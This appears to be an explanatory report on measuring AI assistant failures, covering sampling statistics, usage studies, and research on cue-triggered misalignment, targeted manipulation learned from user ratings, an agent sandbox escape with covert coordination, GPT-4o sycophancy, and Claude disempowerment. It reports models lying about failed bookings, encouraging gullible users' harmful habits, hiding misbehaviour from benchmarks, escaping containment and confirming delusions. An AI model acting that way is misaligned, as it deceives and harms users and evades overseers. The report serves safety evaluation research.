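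Cleaning a log can remove the prompts a safety tester most needs. Before drawing its sample of 100,000 conversations, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* excluded those that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and those that ended in an immediate refusal. That makes sense for a study of everyday failures, but a failure rate from the sample would not apply to the excluded conversations.

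Health questions are common enough in public logs to study separately. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) filtered large chat datasets down to 11,000 health conversations. They found that some users left out relevant facts and others asked leading questions that could push a model into agreeing with them. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of conversations for studying what users think as they chat, health and medicine made up 5.5% and relationships 6.2%.

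### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's largest published study of its own traffic. The researchers drew about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each, and used a language model to sort the messages into 24 categories. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together accounted for about 77% of use. Tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages and computer programming 4.2%. The programming share on Arena in 2025 was about six times as high, though the two studies classified prompts differently and Chatterji and colleagues suspected that much programming had moved to other products.

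The 24 categories are too broad to isolate most high-stakes requests. One combines health with fitness, beauty and self-care. The published percentages imply that this category and creative ideation together made up a little under 10% of messages, so health alone made up less. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, which would include many ordinary conversations and some crises. No category is specifically for law, crises or tasks that a model carries out by itself with tools. A request to check a tenancy agreement would probably count as editing. ChatGPT's consumer plans handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a category with only 0.1% of messages would still receive 2.6 million a day.

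Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who weren't logged in, had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, or gave their age as under 18. They also excluded deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and all business and education plans. People may be especially likely to delete sensitive conversations, and OpenAI may have banned some accounts for dangerous use, so the missing messages could well be riskier than average. More recent figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) still omit enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI says these figures probably underrepresent business and technical use.

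Use also varies by place and over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that personal use accounted for 55% to 64% of conversations and that health and wellness was prominent in every country. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found less practical guidance and more writing and self-expression in WildChat's Australian conversations than in OpenAI's global data. The participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) increasingly used ChatGPT for health and mental health, so a sample that was accurate when collected goes out of date.

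A prompt can also lose its warning signs when a tester removes it from its conversation. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. The researchers scored each answer first by itself and then in light of what the user had revealed earlier. The second method raised the share of answers rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points. A test built from isolated messages would miss that difference even if it had the right share of health questions.

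### Testing one kind of prompt more heavily

The researcher chooses the mix of prompts in a fixed set. Angell and colleagues' 313 requests, for example, were all plainly harmful. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the industry's usual safety tests as a mixture of artificial, handwritten and real prompts that developers choose because they are difficult, adversarial or high-severity. Such a set contains a far larger share of dangerous prompts than ordinary use does, so its failure rate can't be taken as the failure rate in ordinary use. Stratified sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous prompts and still estimate the overall rate.

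Suppose that crisis conversations are 0.1% of an assistant's traffic, that the model fails dangerously in 1% of them, and that it never fails this way elsewhere. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. A tester who samples all traffic at random needs the same 300,000 conversations as before for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. On average, only 300 of those will be crisis conversations, so a tester who samples only crisis conversations needs about 300 for the same chance.

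To estimate the overall rate, the tester divides the traffic into kinds of conversation, or strata, and weights the result from each by its share:

p̂ = w₁(f₁/n₁) + w₂(f₂/n₂) + … + wₖ(fₖ/nₖ)

Here w is a stratum's share of real traffic, n is the number of conversations tested from it, and f is the number of failures among them. If crises make up 0.1% of traffic and 100 of 10,000 tested crisis conversations are failures, crises contribute 0.001 × 100/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall failure rate. The standard error is about 10% of that estimate. Random sampling from all traffic would need around 10 million conversations to be as precise.

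The method works only if somebody has identified the right stratum beforehand. Suppose the tester also samples 10,000 conversations from the rest of the traffic and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate there could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times what crises contribute to the overall rate. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 there, the tester would need 300,000 conversations without a failure, just as with random sampling. The 300 crisis tests are enough to find the crisis failure, but they provide no evidence about dangerous mistakes in other areas, such as tax advice.

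The shares must also be right. If crises make up 0.2% of traffic, the estimate above is half what it should be. None of the usage studies gives a figure for crises, so the developer would have to search its traffic with a classifier, a program that sorts conversations by type.

False alarms from the classifier do little damage. Suppose it catches every crisis but also flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The flagged stratum is then about 0.2% of traffic, and the model fails in about 0.5% of it, so the failure rate across all traffic is still 1 in 100,000. The tester needs about 600 conversations instead of 300. Missed crises are more serious, because they fall into the rest of the traffic, which the tester samples thinly. The classifier is especially likely to miss a person who is in danger but doesn't mention it.

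The estimate also requires the tester to sample conversations at random within each stratum. Three hundred crisis prompts that a researcher invented may reveal the failure, but the failure rate on them may differ from the rate in real crises, where people ramble, change the subject or leave out the most important fact.

### When the sample contains no examples

Reweighting can correct a sample that has too few prompts of some kind, as long as it has some. A tester converts results from a test distribution D to a deployment distribution D* by multiplying the result on each prompt x by D*(x)/D(x), the ratio of the prompt's frequency in deployment to its frequency in the test. If crisis prompts are ten times as common in deployment as in an arena sample, each crisis result counts ten times. But if the sample contains just one crisis prompt, the crisis part of the estimate depends on a single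 answer.

If the test distribution gives a situation zero probability, the ratio requires division by zero, and no weighting can supply the missing results. Let z be the share of deployment that the test never covers, and p the failure rate everywhere else. The overall rate can then be anything from (1 − z)p, if the model never fails in the untested situation, to (1 − z)p + z, if it always does. With z = 1% and p = 1 in 100,000, the overall rate is between about 1 in 100,000 and just over 1 in 100. Running more of the same tests makes the estimate of p more precise but hardly narrows this range.

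An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands or editing files. OpenAI notes that one run can depend on hundreds of tool calls. A rater who compares single answers sees none of these actions. A small risk per action adds up over a long run. If each action has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious damage, a run of 300 actions has about a 3% chance of doing so. The damage may also come from a sequence of steps that would each look harmless to a rater.

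In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board they were not supposed to have.

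The incident was a severe failure that depended on tools, time and contact between agents, none of which are part of a vote between two chat answers. It came to light during a test in which the models could take actions. The tasks and safeguards were unusual, so we can't use the incident to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

Arena now has a leaderboard for agents, so preference scores no longer leave out agents altogether. Its votes are evidence about a particular deployment only if visitors' tasks resemble that deployment. A vote on a finished web page may not reflect what the model did while building it, and a visitor's project is unlikely to involve a company's payroll system.

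### What each way of choosing prompts can estimate

| Choice of prompts | What it can estimate | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Usage-weighted: a random sample of real traffic | How often a failure occurs in that traffic, even if nobody predicted which prompts cause it | Failures too rare to turn up in the sample, and users or situations missing from the traffic |
| Stratified: extra tests of chosen kinds of prompt | The failure rate for each kind, and an overall rate if the shares are known | Precision about everything outside the chosen kinds |
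| Adversarial: prompts that testers write or search for to make the model fail | Whether a failure is possible, and what can trigger it | How often it happens in use; a search that finds nothing sets no upper limit |

OpenAI replays recent traffic through a new model to estimate how often bad behaviour will occur, but doesn't expect this to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It still relies on targeted and adversarial tests for rare, severe risks. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million.

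Adversarial testers choose prompts to make a model fail, so their success rate doesn't measure how often it fails in deployment. If 40 out of 200 attacks succeed, the 20% success rate applies only to those attacks and depends on the tester's skill. The same model could fail a thousand times a day in deployment or not at all.

Testers can combine the methods. An adversarial search may find a dangerous kind of prompt that nobody had thought to list. The developer can then look for it in real traffic and, if it appears, make it a stratum and sample it heavily. If a reliable search of a million random conversations finds no examples, then by the rule of three, its share is below 3 in a million with 95% confidence. Even if the model failed on every such prompt, they would cause fewer than 3 failures per million conversations. That limit applies to the traffic the developer searched, and OpenAI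 warns that past traffic may not predict future traffic well after a major product change or the release of a new tool.

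## Experiments with models that misbehave only for some users or inputs

A developer can test a dangerous kind of prompt heavily only after someone has identified it. Several research groups have trained models that behave well in most conversations but badly when a particular cue appears, such as a sign that the user is gullible or a question about fishing. Because the researchers know the cue, they can test the same model with and without it and check whether ordinary evaluations would have detected the bad behavior.

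### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training and is now several generations old.

A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, so a method that needs pairs of answers can't use it directly. The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which *KTO* (2024) introduced and which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. The name refers to two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In this case the reference is a fixed copy of the model. As *MR-Align* (2025) sets out, an answer y to a prompt x gets the score

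r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer and π_ref is the probability that the fixed copy gives it. The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely. KTO raises the scores of answers labelled good and lowers those of answers labelled bad.

Williams and colleagues repeated this in rounds. In each round, the current model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad, trained the model on them with KTO, and began the next round with the updated model. When the ratings stopped rising, they kept the version with the highest average rating, because a developer would probably do the same.

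They set up four kinds of task in which a harmful answer could earn a better rating than a good one.

| Task | Why harmful answers earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk: a user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence | Users liked encouragement to go ahead | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking-assistance: a user wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool's output | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
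| Action-advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Users who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political-questions: a user asks about a divisive subject | Users liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medicines from her workplace to buy lottery tickets. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to hide it. Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

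### When only 2% of users reward harm

In those experiments every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which is especially unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy task with mixed populations. In one, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. The model could read notes about each user, which implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot and that the other 98% were independent.

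The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users and to give appropriate advice to the rest. When two users differed only in their character traits, it encouraged the harmful behaviour in one and advised the other properly. Training on the highest-rated conversations gives a small group more influence than it has on the average rating. If 2% of conversations earn the highest ratings, they can make up about a third of the top sixteenth.

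The cue for harmful behavior can be arbitrary, so a tester who thinks to try gullible users might still miss it. In a follow-up experiment, half the users rewarded harm, and the model could identify them only by whether their notes mentioned red things or blue things. It learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility. In another version, both groups began with the same message, and the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harm, but also in 20% of conversations with the others.

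The researchers then ran two public tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Training often left the scores on these tests unchanged, even when every user had rewarded harm. In the 2% condition, the scores did not differ from those of the original model.

Two per cent is not rare by the standards of the calculations above. If the model misbehaves with every user it targets, a tester who reads about 150 of these therapy conversations, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of seeing it happen. The benchmarks were much larger (one had 1,070 quiz questions, each in four versions), but they consisted of quiz questions, requests for comments on poems and arguments, and unfinished sentences, so no number of extra items of these kinds would have exposed the behaviour. The average user rating would not have exposed it either, because 2% of users have little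 effect on an average and these users were pleased.

When the researchers showed other language models the harmful therapy conversations, the models could recognise the harm, but they often missed the subtler nudging in the booking and advice tasks. Most outside evaluators can't run this check because it requires access to the training prompts.

Newer tests come closer to measuring this kind of misbehaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured changes in the beliefs and actions of real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India who talked with a language model about public policy, finance or health. Such a test can reveal that a model targets certain people if the participants include such people and the researchers analyse their results separately.

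### Attempts to remove the behaviour

Developers commonly add safety examples to a model's training data. Williams and colleagues did this in every round, using two public datasets, and safety examples eventually made up as much as 75% of the data. The added examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have concluded that the extra training was working.

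The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which reduced the harm in some tasks. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

### Would this happen with real people?

No real users took part, and in most tasks a copy of the original Llama model supplied the ratings. The booking tool failed every time. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that parts of the set-up were unrealistic and said they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They argued that the result matters if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers.

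Some evidence suggests that people can approve of an assistant that is working against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the model as helpful.

The ratings were also thumbs-style scores from users, not comparisons by paid annotators. Williams and colleagues noted that annotators are harder to target because the model generally has no information about them. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but not ones aimed at a particular person's weaknesses. Annotators are easier to target when they hold the conversation themselves, because they may reveal something about themselves. Visitors to a public arena do this whenever they type a prompt about their own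 lives.

Personalisation could weaken it further. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for training models on individual preferences, but concedes that a model could use its understanding of a user's emotional vulnerabilities to manipulate that user.

### Safety training that the average does not register

A model can also become safer without any visible change in its average performance. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system meant to continue stories without describing injuries. One language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and proposes the next sentence. A second model, the classifier, rejects the sentence if it seems to describe an injury, and the first model tries again. The researchers used injuries that the classifier missed as a stand-in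 for catastrophic failures.

The researchers trained a first classifier on ordinary examples. They then paid contractors to write descriptions of injuries that it missed, had GPT-3 paraphrase these, and gave the contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. They added the results to the training data in batches and trained a new classifier after each one, always on the same total number of examples.

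| Measure | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Missed injuries among 2,447 in randomly drawn text | 2 | 2 |
| Rate at which people preferred the filtered text to unfiltered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |

The last measure is a win rate, so 50% means the filter had no effect on quality. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. One system took twice as long to break as the other, but a reader could not tell which from the win rates alone.

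This stability was partly by design, because Ziegler and colleagues set each classifier's strictness to keep the preference rate close to 50%. The result shows that they could hold quality constant while making failures harder to find, but it doesn't establish that adversarial training always preserves quality.

The count of missed injuries is also too small to show that the failure rate on ordinary text stayed the same. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. A conventional comparison of separate samples would need about 58,000 injuries per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate. Only 2.4% of the random snippets contained an injury, so the researchers would have had to collect and label about 2.4 million snippets per classifier. They made the same point, noting that a test on 100,000 snippets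 had separated their best and worst classifiers by a single miss.

The contractors' times measure how hard it is to find a failure on purpose. The training examples came from the same kind of attack, so the classifier improved on unusual sentences that the story generator would rarely write. This helps against people who search for weaknesses but may do little for ordinary users.

Doubling the time it takes to find a failure does not mean halving the failure rate. A contractor could still break the final system in under half an hour. The contractors' later examples were often borderline, but when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found that the classifier also missed more blatant injuries. So the time depends on who is searching as well as on the model.

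### Misbehaviour that appears only with a cue

More recent experiments have produced cue-dependent behaviour by training models on a mixture of good and bad data. They build on the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving dangerous advice or praising Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Mixing harmless examples into the training data appeared to prevent this.

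In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that mixing harmful training data with harmless data can hide the resulting misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, and it matched the original model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

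The effect was larger with insecure code. When such code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when instructed to format the answer as a piece of Python text. A tester might think to try that format if they knew about the insecure code, but probably not if they knew nothing about the training data.

Further training on harmless conversations made misaligned answers much less common. After 10,000 of these conversations, a model first trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding format, still about ten times its rate on the standard questions.

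Adding harmless data can even create the problem. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

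The researchers' explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the first 5,000 examples, so nothing in those examples ties German to the name rather than the task. The ordinary lists provide that contrast. The researchers found a smaller effect with a harmful trait. A model trained on examples of cheating on tasks, which came with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When the researchers mixed in ordinary examples, the rate rose to 15.7%, while under a normal instruction it stayed about the same as before training. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by itself could therefore find it harmless and still get a harmful model by combining it with clean data.

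Inoculation prompting can leave a similar cue. The developer tells the model during training to do the unwanted thing, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction and behaves well when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious assistant. The trained model later gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking", a prompt that had no such effect on the original model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise found more misalignment when a prompt told the model that it was in "sandbox", "simulation" or "quarantine" mode.

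These were small supervised experiments, in which a model imitates fixed examples. Commercial developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues moved closer to this by training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself. Misalignment under the exact training instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and two similar-looking instructions produced none. Including written reasoning in another model's training data also reduced misalignment. The researchers left full reinforcement learning to future work.

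### Preference scores for the same models

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can pass standard safety questions, but they did not report win rates, so their experiments do not show whether it would also win preference comparisons. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) provides a more direct example, using a deliberately planted trigger. Training raised a Qwen model's helpfulness win score by 18.3 percentage points and also taught it to criticise AI unprompted, which it did in 7% of tests with the trigger.

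El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured approval and misconduct together without using a hidden cue. They trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Here the audience rewarded the bad behaviour with its approval, though again no real people were involved.

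### From experiments to released models

Murray, Qi and colleagues (*Chunky Post-Training*, 2026) looked for behaviour that depends on cues in the prompt in released commercial models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and a version of Grok 4.1. Their program combines features such as a topic or a style of question into prompts, has another model score the answers for a chosen fault, and then favours the features that produced the worst answers.

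It found faults in every model, though most were fairly mild. Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. More worryingly, Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as a riddle about a donkey. When the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled new answers, the faults generally recurred tens of per cent of the time.

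In the search for unjustified refusals, all 75 of the final results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were genuine examples, as were 1% of those for Opus 4.5. Each search typically tried tens of thousands of prompts and kept those that produced the worst answers, so neither figure measures how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Released models can also exploit vulnerable users when an operator tells them to pursue a goal. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models as customer service assistants and gave each one a hidden instruction to promote the option it would not normally recommend. Twelve used a customer's distress or money troubles to push that option. One model that had recommended a $420 refund every time told a customer, under the instruction, that being short of money was a reason to take a $150 voucher. In nine open models, saying that money was tight raised the rate of such exploitation by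 10.4 percentage points more than saying that money was no problem. The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-6.1 Sol, promoted the hidden goal in no more than 2.1% of replies. Because the operator's instruction caused the behavior, these results show what the models can do when directed, not that training had given them a tendency to do it unprompted.

The training experiments prove that a model can score well on ordinary measures and still be disposed to cause serious harm when a cue appears, since one sound example is enough to establish this. We can't infer from them how many released models have such a disposition, because the researchers chose the feedback, the data and usually the cue, and did not randomly sample models in public use. We also can't infer how often real users would supply the cue. A fishing trip comes up in many conversations, but an instruction to answer as Python text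 is probably rare outside programming.

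## What deployed assistants have shown

In the experiments on manipulation, language models played the users and supplied the ratings, so the results do not show whether real people reward an assistant that harms them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published evidence from real users, OpenAI in its explanation of why it withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 and Anthropic in the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues. In both cases, users gave good ratings to behaviour that worried the developer.

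### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

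OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But ratings can also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

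The ratings may not be the only cause. The update also included more recent data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test of the same model trained without the ratings. The experiments with simulated users make the explanation plausible, but they don't show how much each change contributed.

OpenAI had checked the model in several ways before release. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked with the model and judged it by feel. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product with real users, and they seemed to like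 the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage patterns and preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and those preferences amount to a win rate.

None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they complained more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against good test results and satisfied users, and released the model. It later described the decision as "the wrong call" and changed its release rules.

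A few people who talked to the model noticed a problem that the A/B test had missed, though the decision to release it is easier to criticise in hindsight. Testers often find a new version a little odd, and a company that held back every such release would seldom update anything.

### Common flattery and rare harm

The flattery was not rare. If the new version flattered people in one conversation out of five, anyone who read 14 conversations would have a 95% chance of seeing it, and users in the A/B test would have met it often. The test had plenty of examples, but users rated the flattery favourably.

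The serious harm that could follow was rare. Most people who get too much praise for a poem or a business idea come to little harm, but the same agreeable manner is dangerous to someone who believes their neighbours are poisoning them or who is about to stop taking an essential medicine. If one user in a million came to serious harm in a week, that would be 500 of ChatGPT's 500 million users. An A/B test with 100,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them. The harm would also happen away from the chat, so the test data might show only a satisfied user.

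News reports have since linked GPT-4o to deaths. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting that followed long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. Some of the cases involved newer models or other companies' models, and the reports don't establish that a chatbot caused any of them. They also provide little evidence about the April update, which was public for less than a week. OpenAI replaced it with an earlier version of GPT-4o and retired the model only later. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined some of the cases into one proceeding, and argues that the first filings in such cases often leave out relevant facts.

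### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

OpenAI's account has no figures for how often the model flattered anyone or how much users liked it. Sharma and colleagues give such figures for Claude in their study of what they call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers a user if it leaves them with less accurate beliefs, leaves them with value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values.

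A transcript seldom reveals a person's deepest values or what they did afterwards. The researchers therefore mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have this effect. For example, a user with ordinary headaches might ask about a brain tumour. If Claude mentions more common causes and suggests seeing a doctor, the conversation has no disempowerment potential. In Anthropic's summary of the study, confirming a user's self-diagnosis of a rare disease without caveats counts as severe potential.

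The sample was 1,499,397 randomly drawn interactions on Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233 (about 7%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also checked those graded moderate or severe for signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

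| Kind of disempowerment | Typical case | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a user's theory that relatives and government agents are stalking them | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | Claude writes a user's messages to a romantic interest, word for word, over dozens of exchanges | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

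The paper gives the first severe rate as 0.076% and the other two only as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The more exact figures for those two come from Anthropic's summary. Milder cases were far more common, with each kind occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude rarely invented falsehoods in these conversations. Usually the user stated a belief and asked Claude to confirm it, Claude did so emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Most conversations with a potential for false beliefs grew more extreme as they went on, and those about persecution typically lasted at least 30 exchanges. A vote on a single pair of answers would capture only one step of this process. OpenAI similarly said that in its April update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes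 over time.

Rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. An average over all traffic therefore gives a lot of weight to conversations in which this problem rarely arises.

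Some of the apparent real-world consequences were serious. Users who had come to believe in conspiracies ended relationships, confronted the supposed conspirators or prepared public announcements, and some lost money or became isolated. Others sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and regretted it at once, typically saying things like "it wasn't me".

The exact rates depend on how well Opus graded. To check the grading, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That agreement is good enough to show which conversations are worse than others, but 50 conversations are too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 1,300. Opus graded about 1,140 conversations as severe for false beliefs. If it had wrongly given that grade to 1 in 200 of the conversations it read, about 550 of them would be mistakes.

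Other errors lower the measured rates. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. People who regret acting on Claude's advice may never return to say so, and people with false beliefs usually don't know that their beliefs are false. The researchers therefore think their figures for real consequences are probably too low. At 100 million conversations a day, the measured rate for false beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. The numbers for a popular assistant would be large even if the rates were off by a factor of two or three.

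### How users rated these conversations

Claude's users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. The researchers applied the same grading to 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rate was higher than this average among conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment, and the pattern held across subjects.

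Ratings differed more among users who seemed to have suffered real consequences. The thumbs-up rate fell well below the average when there were signs that people had acted against their own values, often because those signs were expressions of regret. Someone who has sent a disastrous message, for example, may soon find out that it was a mistake. The rate stayed above the average when people had adopted false beliefs. A person who now believes in a plot against them thinks they have learned something important.

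Users who had apparently taken on value judgements that were not their own also gave a thumbs-up less often than average. This result deserves less weight, because the researchers could not find a clear example for checking that part of the grading, and the main sample contained none.

These ratings are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and they probably do so more often when it was very good or very bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. People who ask an assistant to settle a question may be easier to please than people who ask it to fix a program, though the consistency across subjects is evidence against this.

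Timing could also explain part of the gap. The thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and conversations with a potential for disempowerment became more common over the same period. If most of those conversations came from the later months, their thumbs-up rate would be higher even if users were indifferent to disempowerment, but by at most about 4 percentage points.

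The ratings show fairly clearly that users did not rate these conversations lower. A developer watching the thumbs-up rate for signs of this problem would have found none, except in the few cases where the user later regretted something and mentioned it.

### What a preference model favours

Users tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A preference model trained on human comparisons might correct for this bias or share it. Sharma and colleagues tested one the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

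The study began with 3,600 conversations written by Opus 4.5, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering reply. It kept the 360 that most often drew such a reply from Haiku 4.5 when Haiku was instructed to validate the user and give firm orders. Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and Opus graded whether each answer supported disempowerment.

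The test used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model scores N answers to the same prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. The larger N is, the more strongly the preference model influences the result.

Suppose each answer has a 50% chance of being disempowering. A selector that avoided such answers whenever possible would pick one from a set of 32 only if all 32 were disempowering, which would happen less than once in four billion prompts. A selector whose choices were unrelated to disempowerment would pick a disempowering answer half the time, however many answers it chose from. The preference model came close to the second case, since the share of disempowering answers it picked did not change substantially as the number of answers rose to 32.

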